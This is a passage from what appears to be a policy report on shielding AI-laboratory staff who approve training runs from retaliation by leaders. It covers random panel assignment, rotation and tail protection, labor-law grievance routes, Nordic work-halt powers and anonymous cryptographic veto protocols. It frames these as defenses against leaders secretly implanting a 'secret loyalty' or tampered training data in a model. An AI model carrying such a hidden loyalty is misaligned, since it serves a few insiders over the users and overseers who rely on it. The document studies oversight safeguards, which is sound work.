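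A laboratory's leaders employ the engineers who would probably write the software that draws its panels. The laboratory could ask an outside body to run the draw and regularly compare the list of draws with the changes that went into each model. It could also use the test from Madagascar. If panels of three come from a pool of 40, each approver should sit on 7.5% of them, so a team that submitted 200 requests would expect to meet any particular approver about 15 times. If it met one of them 30 times, someone should investigate.

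### Experiments on staff rotation

An approver and a requester who deal with each other for years have time to trade favors. After the German government ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts, Abbink tested whether separating such pairs reduces bribery in *Staff Rotation* (1999). A journal published the work in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

Students at the University of Bonn played 30 rounds of a game for money, some as firms and others as public officials. In each round, a firm could offer an official a bribe of up to nine units of play money, which tripled in value if the official accepted it. The official then chose between an honest decision, which paid both players 36 units, and a manipulated one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other participants 3. An accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all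 their earnings.

When the software matched firms and officials at random in every round, the average bribe was 43.7% lower than when the pairs stayed the same. The share of manipulated decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Firms offered less, and officials who had taken a bribe were less likely to return the favor.

Later experiments found similar effects on officials but less consistent effects on firms. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) also found that officials returned the favor less often when they dealt with strangers. The German participants who played firms seemed to anticipate this and offered bribes less often. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favor. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but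 officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

These games fit a dishonest research team better than a dishonest chief executive. Rotation worked in Bonn because a firm that had received a favor could not count on meeting the same official again. A chief executive can promote or punish an approver years later, even after she has left the panel. Rotation would therefore be most useful for preventing quiet arrangements between an approver and the colleagues whose work she checks. Approvers would also need protection from removal to withstand pressure from leadership.

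### Audit partners

US law requires accounting firms to rotate the partner who leads the audit of a public company, in the hope that a new partner will take a fresh look at the accounts and be less attached to the client. Several studies have examined whether this happens, and their results are mixed at best.

*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, has the largest sample here. They used regulators' data for 2008 to 2014, which covered 2,385 mandatory rotations at 3,300 companies, according to CFO Dive. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that new partners brought a fresh perspective.

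Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, examined 171 rotations between 2003 and 2019. Their only statistically significant evidence suggests that serious errors in the accounts become more likely after a rotation, particularly if the accounting firm has not worked for the client for long. They acknowledge that the evidence is limited, but it is what one would expect if new partners miss things that their predecessors would have caught.

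The result most favorable to rotation is in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017). Companies whose audit partner had rotated made errors about as often as other companies, but they discovered and announced more errors in accounts they had already published. This suggests that the new partners took a fresh look. An approver who replaces a compliant colleague might likewise find a flaw in data that the colleague let through, so it would make sense to have new approvers re-examine a sample of old decisions.

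Rotation also costs money and time, although studies differ on how much of the cost the client pays. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* reports significantly higher fees and later audit reports just after a rotation. Gipper and colleagues found that fees fell while the auditors' hours rose, so the accounting firms may have absorbed the cost.

Partner rotation may have produced weak results partly because it barely changes the incentives. The client keeps the same accounting firm and still pays it, and the new partner has as much reason as the old one to keep the client happy. The reforms in Gujarat and Italy, which produced much larger improvements, ended the client's choice of auditor. Most US audit partners may also have been doing good work already, leaving rotation little to improve. Either way, a laboratory that can adopt only one of the two measures should choose random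 assignment.

### Lost expertise and scarce specialists

A new approver needs time to learn what normal training data looks like and which shortcuts a particular team tends to take. If this takes six months, approvers spend half of a one-year term learning, but only an eighth of a four-year term. Accounting firms reduce the problem by "shadowing", in which the next partner prepares before taking over. Gipper and colleagues also found that a change of partner was more disruptive when several members of the audit team were new to the client at once, which is another reason to stagger approvers' terms.

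Random assignment can also produce a panel without the right expertise. Suppose eight of the forty approvers understand the scoring systems used in reinforcement learning. A random panel of three would include none of them half the time, and would have little chance of spotting a subtle change to the rewards. The laboratory could reserve one seat for a randomly drawn specialist and fill the others from the rest of the pool. Leaders would then know which eight people to win over, but they would still have to get past the other two panel members.

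In a later abstract of her study, Vannutelli reports that Italian towns improved more when the auditor they drew had more expertise. She suggests a possible trade-off between bias and information, since the people who know an organization best are often the closest to it. An AI laboratory would face a harsher trade-off, because the engineers who best understand a training run are usually the ones building it.

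Panels also require more reviewers. If every request needed three approvers, the forty part-time engineers would have eight minutes for each review instead of 24. A laboratory would probably have to reserve panels for major runs and for changes to rewards and values, and assign each routine change to one randomly drawn reviewer. Rotation adds to the shortage. If members must take a break as long as their term, forty seats require eighty qualified people, which may be more than a laboratory has in its most specialized fields.

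### When a term ends

If leaders decide when each approver rotates out, they can use rotation to remove someone without dismissing her. They can transfer a difficult engineer, perhaps with a promotion, just before a run they expect her to refuse, and present the move as good practice.

Fixed terms prevent this. The laboratory sets the end date when it appoints an approver and treats any earlier transfer as a removal, which needs the same consent as a dismissal. A careless approver may therefore stay for years, but random assignment limits the damage, since one member of a pool of forty sits on only 7.5% of panels.

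Evidence from the Italian reform supports making approvers' terms non-renewable. Before the reform, 57% of auditors got a second term, and Vannutelli points out that mayors could retaliate against an auditor by refusing one. The random draw reduced reappointments to 1%. It improved finances more in towns where the last auditor chosen before the reform was in a first term than in towns where that auditor was in a second. This suggests that auditors who still hoped for reappointment had been more lenient.

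A fixed term still leaves the approver exposed when it ends and she returns to working full-time for managers whose runs she may have refused. If she expects them to punish her, she may become more reluctant to refuse runs as that date approaches. The solution is tail protection, which continues after the term ends, like the extra year that German law gives data protection and radiation protection officers.

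A year of protection after an approver's term may be slightly too short. If her term ends just after an annual review, the next review comes almost twelve months later, and the pay and layoff decisions that depend on it come after that. Eighteen months would cover those decisions. The period should also start only when the last run she reviewed has finished, or a requester could wait for her protection to expire before reopening a dispute.

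Tail protection increases the number of people who are hard to dismiss, but longer terms reduce the increase. If nobody returns to the pool, the number protected at any time is:

seats × (1 + length of tail / length of term)

If protection lasts eighteen months after a term ends, forty seats with one-year terms mean 100 protected people at any time, while four-year terms mean 55. The laboratory could also weaken the protection once a term ends. A former approver can no longer veto anything, so the laboratory does not need to keep her in a particular role. It could be allowed to transfer her but required to prove that any dismissal, pay cut or poor rating had nothing to do with her refusals.

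Tail protection does not stop leaders from rewarding an approver. A manager can hint that an engineer who approves a run this year will lead a team next year. A board committee could review promotions of former approvers during the tail period, though it would have trouble distinguishing a reward for compliance from one for good engineering. Random assignment makes such hints less useful because the manager cannot know whether the engineer will be on the panel that votes on the run.

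## Collective grievance rights

An engineer whose manager punishes her for refusing a training run usually has to bring the complaint herself. A collective grievance right lets a group, normally a union, bring it instead, in the group's own name. The group pays the lawyers and decides how far to take the complaint.

Suppose ten reviewers object because managers keep sending them training data without any record of where it came from. The union can file a grievance without naming any of the ten, so leaders who want to retaliate must punish all of them or guess who started it. If leaders dismissed one at random, each reviewer would face a tenth of the risk she would face alone. In practice, leaders would look for the organizer. The grievance also would not hide who had vetoed which run, since leaders could still see that in the approval software.

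### A grievance under a union contract

Most US union contracts contain a for-cause standard, called "just cause", which also covers lesser punishments such as suspensions.

An engineer covered by such a contract might refuse to approve a batch of conversations, and her manager might dismiss her a month later for missing a deadline. She and her union steward would first raise the dismissal with the manager, usually within a few weeks. If he didn't change his mind, the union would put the grievance in writing, cite the clause it thinks the company broke, and send it to a more senior manager and then to the company's labor relations staff. Each would have a fixed number of days to answer. Many grievances are settled or withdrawn during these steps.

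Otherwise the union can demand arbitration. The two sides choose an arbitrator, often by taking turns striking names from a list until one remains. The company presents its case first and must prove just cause. Arbitrators typically ask whether the engineer knew the rule, whether the company investigated fairly, whether it treats other employees the same way, and whether dismissal was proportionate. They can order the company to take her back and pay her lost wages. In three 1960 decisions known as the Steelworkers Trilogy, the US Supreme Court told judges to enforce an award that rests on the contract, even if they would have read the contract differently.

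This procedure suits approvers because the dismissed engineer doesn't have to prove her manager's motive. If the company says it dismissed her for missing deadlines but tolerates missed deadlines from everyone else, she will probably win. The union can also demand documents relevant to the grievance, although a company may resist, as Boeing did when it refused to give its engineers' union an investigators' report.

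The grievance procedure is also seriously flawed for this purpose because arbitrators generally expect employees to obey an order they disagree with and file a grievance afterwards. The main exceptions are illegal orders and orders that would endanger the employee. An approver ordered to sign would therefore have to sign first, and a grievance can't undo a finished run. A contract for approvers would have to state that refusing is part of the job and that nobody may order an approver to sign.

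Arbitration is also slow, often taking many months and sometimes more than a year. The contract could require a hearing within days for disputes about a refusal, and keep the engineer on the list of approvers until the arbitrator decides.

An approver also depends on the union's support. Under *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967), a union may drop a member's grievance unless its decision is arbitrary, discriminatory or in bad faith. Most members of a union at an AI laboratory would be engineers who want training runs to succeed, and many would own shares that gain value when the runs do. They might decide that one cautious approver is not worth defending. The union could reduce this risk by letting a committee of approvers decide which refusals to defend.

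### Staff without a union

Few American software engineers have a union contract. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites federal statistics showing that 3.7% of workers in computer and mathematical occupations are unionized, compared with 10% in other fields.

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives the rest some protection. It entitles employees to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, and the Act forbids employers from punishing them for it.

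The leading case is *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962). Seven workers walked out of a Baltimore machine shop on a bitterly cold morning in January 1959 because the furnace that heated it had broken down. The company fired them for leaving without permission. They had no union and had made no specific demand before they left. The Supreme Court still upheld the labor board's order to reinstate them with back pay, and held that it did not matter whether the walkout was reasonable.

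Reviewers who jointly refused a run would resemble the machinists in some ways, but the machinists stopped work altogether. Section 7 generally does not protect a partial strike, in which employees stay at work and keep their pay but refuse selected tasks. A company could argue that reviewers who rejected a run and went back to writing code had staged a partial strike. The reviewers could answer that they had withheld no work, because the company had asked them for a decision and they had given one. The reviewers' argument seems better, but a board or court would have to extend existing law to accept it.

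An engineer who refuses alone has a weaker claim, because section 7 protects only "concerted" activity. She must normally act with other employees, on their behalf, or to get them to act. In *Miller Plastic* (2023), the labor board said it would look at all the circumstances to decide whether one person's conduct was concerted. *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB*, a Mondaq article by employers' lawyers, calls this test very ambiguous and criticizes it for protecting individual gripes. The board's chief prosecutor wants the board to reconsider it. An engineer who has doubts about a batch of data would therefore be wise to discuss them with a colleague in writing before she refuses.

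A union contract would solve this problem. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to take out a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty. His contract said the company would not require drivers to use unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court held that an employee who honestly and reasonably relies on such a clause is engaged in concerted activity, even if nobody joins him, because employees won the clause by acting together. A clause that let approvers refuse data of unknown origin could make one engineer's refusal concerted activity too.

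### Whether power over a run costs an approver her rights

The Act does not protect supervisors, who use independent judgment to do things like hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees. Most approvers judge a piece of work and have no authority over the person who did it, so they are probably not supervisors. A team leader who assigns reviews to others might be a supervisor.

The exclusion of "managerial employees" is a bigger threat to approvers. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court held that Congress had intended this exclusion, although the Act does not state it. The Court said it covers everyone who formulates and carries out management policy, whether or not they deal with labor relations. The case concerned buyers in a company's purchasing department, and the Court sent it back to the labor board, which decided that the buyers were not managers.

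The Court applied the exclusion to professionals in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980). By five votes to four, it held that the university's full-time professors were managers because they effectively decided what to teach, how to grade and whom to admit. The professors argued that they exercised independent professional judgment rather than acting for management. The majority rejected this argument because the university relied on that judgment to set its policies.

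A laboratory could make a similar argument about approvers. Its models are its main product, and its approvers decide which training runs go ahead. If they also write the rules on what data is acceptable, and leaders nearly always accept their decisions, they look a lot like Yeshiva's professors. This has a troubling implication, because a company that respects its approvers' vetoes has a better case for denying them legal protection than one that overrules them whenever it likes.

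The approvers have good counterarguments. Under *Yeshiva*, professionals remain covered if their decisions are limited to routine professional duties on projects assigned to them. The Court cited with approval labor board decisions that treated architects and engineers as employees even when they led teams. Checking a batch of data against the company's rules is much closer to that work than to running a university. The approvers' veto is also narrow, because they can stop a run but cannot choose which model to build or how much to spend. In *Pacific Lutheran University* (2014), the board required universities to prove that professors control policy in practice, not just on paper.

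Boeing's unit members are some practical evidence that approvers can have union representation. They can refuse approval, and the engineers' union still represented two of them in a dispute over their ratings. But they act for the FAA, so it is harder to say that they carry out Boeing's policy than that training-run approvers carry out their employer's.

The likely outcome depends on the kind of approval:

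| Approver | Company's best argument for exclusion | Best answer | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer who reviews routine changes | Her veto can stop a product | She applies rules that others wrote | Covered |
| Specialist who reviews changes to rewards and values | Her team decides how the model should behave | Leaders set the goals, and she checks the work against them | Uncertain |
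| Executive who makes go/no-go decisions | The decision is company policy | None that is convincing | Excluded |

The uncertainty affects the specialists whose refusals matter most for preventing a secret loyalty. A laboratory could strengthen their legal position by having a board committee write the criteria and letting the specialists only apply them. The committee could then weaken the criteria, however, so the specialists would gain legal protection but lose some control. Alternatively, the laboratory could promise by contract to dismiss them only for cause. The Act does not prevent an employer from making such a promise to managers, even though it does not require the employer to bargain with them.

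### Public safety as a working condition

The Act protects an approver it covers only if they are acting for the "mutual aid or protection" of employees. The machinists in Baltimore were protesting the cold in their own workplace. An engineer who refuses a run because the finished model might secretly serve the chief executive is mainly worried about other people, so the refusal may not be protected.

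The Supreme Court read the phrase broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), which protected employees who distributed leaflets about political issues such as the minimum wage. But the Court also accepted that some activity is too loosely related to employees' interests to qualify. The labor board has several times denied protection to employees who raised public safety concerns on this ground. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004) it refused to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had called out of concern for the residents. In *Five Star Transportation* (2007) school bus drivers wrote letters to stop a school district from giving its contract to a new company. The board protected the drivers who raised concerns about their pay and conditions, but not those who wrote only about general matters such as children's safety.

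An employer would cite both cases against an engineer who objected to a model because it was dangerous. She would be better protected if she complained that reviewers get only a few minutes per request, or that managers give them poor ratings for refusing. Those are ordinary working conditions, and fixing them would also make the public safer. But she would have to base her case on something other than her real concern. If she admitted under questioning that she had thought only about the public, she could lose, as the nurses did.

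US employers must bargain over wages, hours and other terms of employment, but not over every decision about what to produce. A union probably could not force a laboratory to bargain over whether to train a particular model, but it could demand to bargain over how the laboratory disciplines employees who refuse to approve one, because discipline is a term of employment.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025). They would have to report it to government officials or to someone inside the company. Gantt, a law student who wants Congress to pass the bill, notes that it covers contractors, whom California's SB 53 leaves out. Like SB 53, though, the bill protects individuals who disclose information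 and might not protect someone who refuses to approve a training run but reports nothing. It also would not give a group the right to bring a grievance.

### The labor board in 2026

To enforce her rights under section 7, a dismissed engineer has to file a charge with the labor board within six months; she cannot sue her employer herself. The board's general counsel, who is its chief prosecutor, decides whether to take the case. According to The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026), nobody can review a decision not to prosecute. If the general counsel drops a strong case, the engineer cannot pursue it any further under section 7.

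The labor board has been poorly placed to help anyone quickly. For about a year after President Trump removed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, it had fewer than the three members it needs to set precedent. It regained them on January 7, 2026. The Supreme Court ended removal protections for agencies at the end of June, according to a news list on the site that published Gantt's article. If the ruling covers the labor board, as seems likely, approvers who want protection from dismissal must seek it from officials whom the president can dismiss at will.

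The board's staff are also overstretched. Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Begins Hiring Push in Field Offices to Tackle Case Backlog* reports that the agency had 17,000 open investigations in early March, about 10,000 of them more than six months old, and that its field offices had about 75% of the employees they needed. New charges now go onto an unassigned list until someone is free to handle them, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Has 17,000 Open Unfair Labor Cases, Operations Chief Says*.

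The situation had improved by late summer. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, Carey (2026) says staff have finished investigating 9,247 of the cases she inherited when she became general counsel in January, cutting that backlog by more than half. This figure leaves out charges filed since then, so it does not show how long a new one would take. A finished investigation may also end in a dismissal. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, found that the board dismissed 34.7% of charges that unions filed against employers between January 2025 and late April 2026, up from 20.5% in 2024. The dismissal rate for charges from individual workers rose by 10.7 percentage points. Some of these charges may have been weak, so the increase alone does not prove that the board has become less willing to help.

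A procedural change could hurt approvers in particular. According to the law firm Proskauer, people who file charges must now send detailed factual support, including a timeline of events, within two weeks. A dismissed engineer can no longer look up the messages that show what happened, so she would need help from colleagues, or from a union that had kept its own records.

The law is becoming less favorable to employees. Republicans have held a 3–1 majority on the board since August, and Carey has asked it to reconsider several Biden-era decisions. On September 23 it changed the rules for employees who misbehave during protected activity, in a case about a worker who had complained at a heated safety meeting. Employers can now avoid liability by showing that they would have imposed the same punishment without the protected activity (The Legal 500, *NLRB Returns To Mixed-Motive Standard For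 Punishment Of Employee Misconduct*, 2026). An approver who loses her temper with a requester therefore gives her company a better defense than it had a year ago. Section 7 claims are slow and the section's scope is shrinking, so a contractual promise of rapid arbitration would probably be worth more to her.

### Safety representatives in Sweden and Norway

Sweden gives ordinary employees a direct power to stop work. Under chapter 6 of its Work Environment Act, a workplace with at least five employees must have a safety representative. The local union appoints the representative if it has a collective agreement with the employer. Otherwise, the employees choose one.

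A representative who finds a problem first asks the employer to fix it. If the employer does not, she can take the request to the Swedish Work Environment Authority, which must decide whether to order a remedy. If the work poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health and the employer won't act, she can halt it until the authority makes a decision. She is not liable for what the halt costs the company, even if the authority disagrees with her.

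The employer may not obstruct her or worsen her working conditions because of the role. When the role ends, she is entitled to the position and terms she would have had if she had never taken it. This protection is useful because it covers missed promotions and pay rises as well as dismissal. An employer that breaks these rules must pay damages.

Sweden has roughly 100,000 safety representatives, who order at most a few hundred halts a year. This should reassure an AI company that expects protected staff to stop its work constantly. Halts may be rare because employers fix problems knowing that the representative could stop the work, or because representatives hesitate to use a power that would make them unpopular.

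Norway's Working Environment Act gives safety representatives a very similar power. They can halt work that puts employees' lives or health in immediate danger if the danger cannot be averted any other way, and the Labour Inspection Authority then decides whether the work can resume. They too are not liable for the company's losses, and the employer must ensure that they don't lose income or get worse terms of employment. The main difference is that Norwegian employees elect their representatives, whereas Swedish unions usually appoint them. Election would suit an AI laboratory without a union and would prevent its leaders from appointing a compliant representative, though they could still campaign for one.

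Neither law would cover a training run that endangers only the public. A laboratory would have to adopt the method with a different trigger, such as reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has tampered with the training data. An engineer who noticed a suspicious batch could then tell the representative, who would pause the run in her own name while a board committee investigated. The engineer would not have to confront anyone, and the representative would have strong protection. Training software saves a model's weights at intervals, so the laboratory could resume the run from the last save, but it would still pay for the idle chips. If the computing cost $2 million a day, a two-day review would cost $4 million.

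The quick outside decision makes such a strong power tolerable to employers. A representative can stop the work but cannot keep it stopped, so a mistake delays the company by days, not months. But the quick decision also limits the protection against a chief executive who controls the board, since a friendly committee could restart the run within an hour. Sweden avoids this by giving the decision to a public authority. Swedish unions can also send regional safety representatives into smaller workplaces, and the employer cannot dismiss them because it does not employ them.

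### What AI staff have done together

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to create anonymous ways to report concerns, support open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and not retaliate against people who share information about risks. They did not ask for a right to refuse work.

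The letter followed the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and declined to sign an agreement not to criticize it, risking the loss of shares worth about $1.7 million to $2 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, which also barred them from revealing that the agreements existed. Anyone who objected therefore could not easily find out who else did. After Kokotajlo spoke out and journalists investigated, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares and dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement, and Anthropic removed similar terms.

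The signatures also show how exposed current employees felt. Only five of the 13 signatories still worked at one of the companies, and four of them, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The fifth, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, signed by name and was still leading a research team there years later.

Google's staff have acted in larger numbers, mostly over military contracts. The company fired 28 employees in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). More than 600 employees later opposed a deal that lets the US Department of Defense use Google's models for classified work, but Google made the deal anyway.

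In May 2026, DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that their demands included an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse, on moral grounds, to contribute to projects. Google has not agreed to that right, which would be the closest thing to a protected veto that staff at any leading laboratory have won. CWU members at DeepMind backed the request for recognition by 98%, but this is little evidence of support among other staff, and DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionize.

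Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, the British mediation service. The unions had formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*, and business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be outside that scope. DeepMind now uses this limit to argue against a right to refuse projects. According to Steinhorn, whose interviewees support the union, DeepMind's position is that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. Even if the unions win recognition, they may still have to persuade Google to discuss refusals.

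No leading laboratory is known to have recognized a union. At the start of December, DeepMind's London office, which has about 1,200 employees, had yet to hold its formal vote. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that another union, Prospect, had won the right to speak to Google's employees across the UK. That agreement lets Prospect recruit members but not bargain for them. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic are also interested in organizing, partly because they worry about corporate governance that would centralize power. That concern is the most relevant to secret loyalties, but the claim is secondhand.

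These employees have more bargaining power than most. Their skills are scarce, and Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries so much about losing people that it has not laid anyone off in years. This advantage may not last, and some organizers want to unionize now, before the company can claim that AI could replace them.

None of this shows that the same people would refuse a training run. People who sign open letters, such as *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, ask leaders to act and leave the decision with them. Signing takes a minute and delays no projects, whereas an approver who refuses a run delays colleagues she sees every day, and may have to do it again the following week. DeepMind employees have considered going further with "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant. One of them told The National that staff "would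 discuss" such a strike if negotiations failed. In the United States, employees who did this while continuing their other duties would probably be holding a partial strike, for which Google could lawfully dismiss them.

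## Anonymized veto records

A company could record that someone vetoed a training run, and why, while hiding the approver's name from its leaders. Leaders who do not know who vetoed a run cannot single that person out for punishment. Removal protection limits what leaders may do to an approver they have identified, whereas anonymity is meant to keep them from identifying her. Anonymity could therefore also help against punishments that are hard to prove, such as the poor ratings that two Boeing engineers received.

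The requester still needs to know that the run was vetoed, so they can stop it, and why, in enough detail to fix the problem. Someone may also need the approver's name later, for example to investigate an approver who blocks everything.

### Three ways to hide a name

The simplest design is a secret ballot. Each member of a panel marks a card "approve" or "veto" and drops it into a box, and a clerk announces only whether the run may proceed. The clerk should not announce the count, because a count of three vetoes on a panel of three would reveal how everyone voted. The approvers also have to trust the clerk. If the clerk hid a lone veto, the member who cast it would know the result was false but could not say so without revealing her vote.

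In the second design, a custodian outside the company keeps the names secret. An approver sends her veto to the custodian under her own name. The custodian tells the company that a panel member has vetoed the run, passes on the reason, and reveals the name only under conditions that everyone agreed to beforehand. The custodian can also relay the requester's questions. But this design creates a record of names that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. The company could reduce the risk of a leak by encrypting the names and giving each of two custodians half of the key.

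In a cryptographic veto, the approvers' computers exchange public messages that together show whether anybody vetoed. Nobody has to count votes or keep names, and anyone can check the result.

| Design | Who can identify the vetoer | Can she prove later that she vetoed? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret ballot | Nobody, once the clerk has mixed the cards | No | The clerk can misreport the result |
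| Sealed names | The custodian | Yes, with the custodian's help | The custodian can leak or give in to pressure |
| Cryptographic veto | The other panel members, if they all cooperate | Yes, if she has kept her secret number | It gives the result without a reason |

### A cryptographic veto with three approvers

Feng Hao presented the problem as a puzzle in a 2006 post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a computer security blog. A galactic council is deciding in public whether to invade a planet, and one delegate wants to veto the invasion but fears sanctions from the pro-war faction. An older method by the cryptographer David Chaum could let the delegate veto anonymously, but it requires every pair of participants to share a secret key, and two vetoes cancel each other out. The protocol in Hao and Zieliński's *A 2-Round Anonymous Veto Protocol* avoids both problems.

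Their method uses arithmetic with remainders. The approvers agree on a large prime number and a base, g. After every multiplication, they divide by the prime and keep only the remainder. The example here uses a prime of 23 and a base of 2, which are far too small to be secure but easy to check. Division in this arithmetic is also done by multiplying. To divide by 4, for instance, they multiply by 6, because 4 × 6 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1.

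In the first round, each approver picks a secret number x and publishes g^x. If the three secrets are 2, 3 and 4, the approvers publish 4, 8 and 16. Each approver then multiplies the numbers published by those before her on the list and divides by the numbers published by those after her. This gives her g^y, where y depends on the other two approvers' secrets:

y₁ = −(x₂ + x₃)
y₂ = x₁ − x₃
y₃ = x₁ + x₂

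She can calculate g^y without learning y itself. In the example, the three values of g^y are 16, 6 and 9.

In the second round, an approver who consents raises her g^y to the power of her secret x and publishes the result. An approver who vetoes uses a new random number instead of x. Everyone then multiplies the three results. If all three consent, they publish 3, 9 and 6. The product is 162, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

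The remainder is always 1 when nobody vetoes. Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, and here the exponents add up to zero:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ = (−x₁x₂ − x₁x₃) + (x₁x₂ − x₂x₃) + (x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) = 0

Each pair of secrets appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the product is g⁰, or 1.

Suppose the second approver vetoes and picks 6 as her random number. She publishes 12 instead of 9. The product becomes 3 × 12 × 6 = 216, which leaves a remainder of 9, because her exponent no longer cancels the others. Any remainder except 1 means at least one person vetoed. Several vetoes could cancel out by chance, but the probability is negligible with numbers of realistic size.

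Everyone can see that the second approver published 12. To tell whether 12 is a veto, an observer would have to know what she would have published if she had consented. That number is g^(x₂y₂), and the observer has only g^x₂ and g^y₂. With a prime of 23, the observer could try every possible secret. Hao and Zieliński suggest numbers of about 1,024 bits, or roughly 300 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to detect a veto at that size on ordinary computers. The protocol relies on the assumption that no such method exists. This is called the Decision Diffie-Hellman assumption, and it is widely used but unproven.

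The other two approvers can identify her if they work together. They know their own secrets, 2 and 4, so they can calculate that y₂ is −2 and that she would have published 9 if she had consented. On a larger panel, all the other members would have to cooperate to do this. No protocol could hide her identity from two colleagues who trust each other, since each knows the veto was not their own. The published numbers also let them prove to the chief executive that she cast the veto.

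### What the protocol requires

Every message has to be public and signed, and each approver must prove that she knows the secret number behind her message without revealing the number. This proof stops a compliant approver who sends last from choosing a number that cancels an earlier veto.

The last sender has another advantage, which Bag, Azad and Hao point out in *PriVeto*. She can calculate the result before she sends her own message, and may change her vote accordingly. An approver who would rather leave the veto to someone else could wait to see whether anyone has cast one. A vetoer can also find out whether she was the only one by redoing the calculation as if she had consented. Their newer protocol still takes two rounds, but it commits everyone to a vote in the first and prevents a vetoer from learning whether she was the only one.

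Leaders could also save the messages and decode them years later, if someone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break the Diffie-Hellman assumption. *Post-Quantum Anonymous Veto Networks* (Ding, Emery and colleagues, 2020) presents versions that rest on a different mathematical problem, which researchers expect to be too hard for such computers.

The most serious weakness in a workplace is that, after a veto, a chief executive could ask all three approvers to hand over their secret numbers. Anyone who consented can prove it, because her secret matches what she published in both rounds. The vetoer has no matching number, so she can only refuse or confess. The software could prevent this by deleting each secret as soon as the vote is over, but then the vetoer could not prove her veto to a court. The approvers would also need devices that the company doesn't control, because a company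 that can read their screens or record their typing could see how they voted without breaking any cryptography.

### What leaders can still guess

None of the three designs hides a vetoer who reveals her own identity, for example by writing her reason in phrases that her colleagues recognize. The company could offer a list of standard reasons, such as "no record of where the data came from", but a requester often needs more detail to fix a problem. A custodian could instead rewrite the reason in neutral language, or have an AI model outside the company's control do so.

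The reason given for a veto can also identify the panel member who wrote it. If it mentions a file that only one member opened, the access log shows who that was. The company could give every member the same evidence and, whenever one of them asks for another file, send it to them all. Any questions to the requester could go through the custodian too.

Anonymity protects approvers less when leaders already know their opinions. Suppose leaders think that one member of a three-person panel has a 20% chance of vetoing a run and the other two have a 2% chance each. After a veto, the chance that the first member cast one is 0.20 / (1 − 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.98), or about 86%. An approver with a reputation for caution therefore gets little protection from anonymity, although she is probably the person leaders most want to remove. Anonymity gives more protection to an approver who has never caused trouble.

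### How many people it takes to hide one

A veto's anonymity set is the group of people who, as far as an observer can tell, could have cast it. If leaders know only that one member of a panel of three vetoed a run, a member dismissed at random has a one in three chance of being the vetoer. Dismissing all three would certainly remove her, but the company would also lose two people who had approved the run. That loss may deter leaders from mass dismissals, but it won't deter them from giving all three poor ratings, because they lose almost nothing by doing so.

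Even so, anonymity changes the volunteer's dilemma, in which each approver hopes a colleague will veto and bear the loss. Let b again be the benefit of stopping a flawed run, and c the loss from dismissal. If leaders respond to a veto by dismissing one of the N panel members at random, each member has an expected loss of c/N, whoever cast the veto. An approver who vetoes gets b − c/N. If she stays silent, she gets the same amount when a colleague vetoes and nothing otherwise. She therefore gains nothing by waiting, and should veto whenever c/N is less than b. On a panel of three, she should veto if the loss is less than three times the benefit.

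If leaders punish the whole panel, her expected loss from a veto rises from c/N to c. She still gains nothing by waiting, but anonymity no longer makes her less afraid to veto. The model also leaves out her colleagues' feelings. Approvers who expect to suffer for someone else's veto may press one another to sign, and a considerate engineer may approve a run to spare the other two.

A larger panel makes it harder to identify who vetoed a run, but it takes more staff time and produces more mistaken vetoes. The table assumes that each review of a major run takes ten hours and, as before, that each approver wrongly refuses 5% of sound runs.

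| Panel size | Suspicion of each member | Staff time | Chance of blocking a sound run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 33% | 30 hours | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 50 hours | 23% |
| 10 | 10% | 100 hours | 40% |
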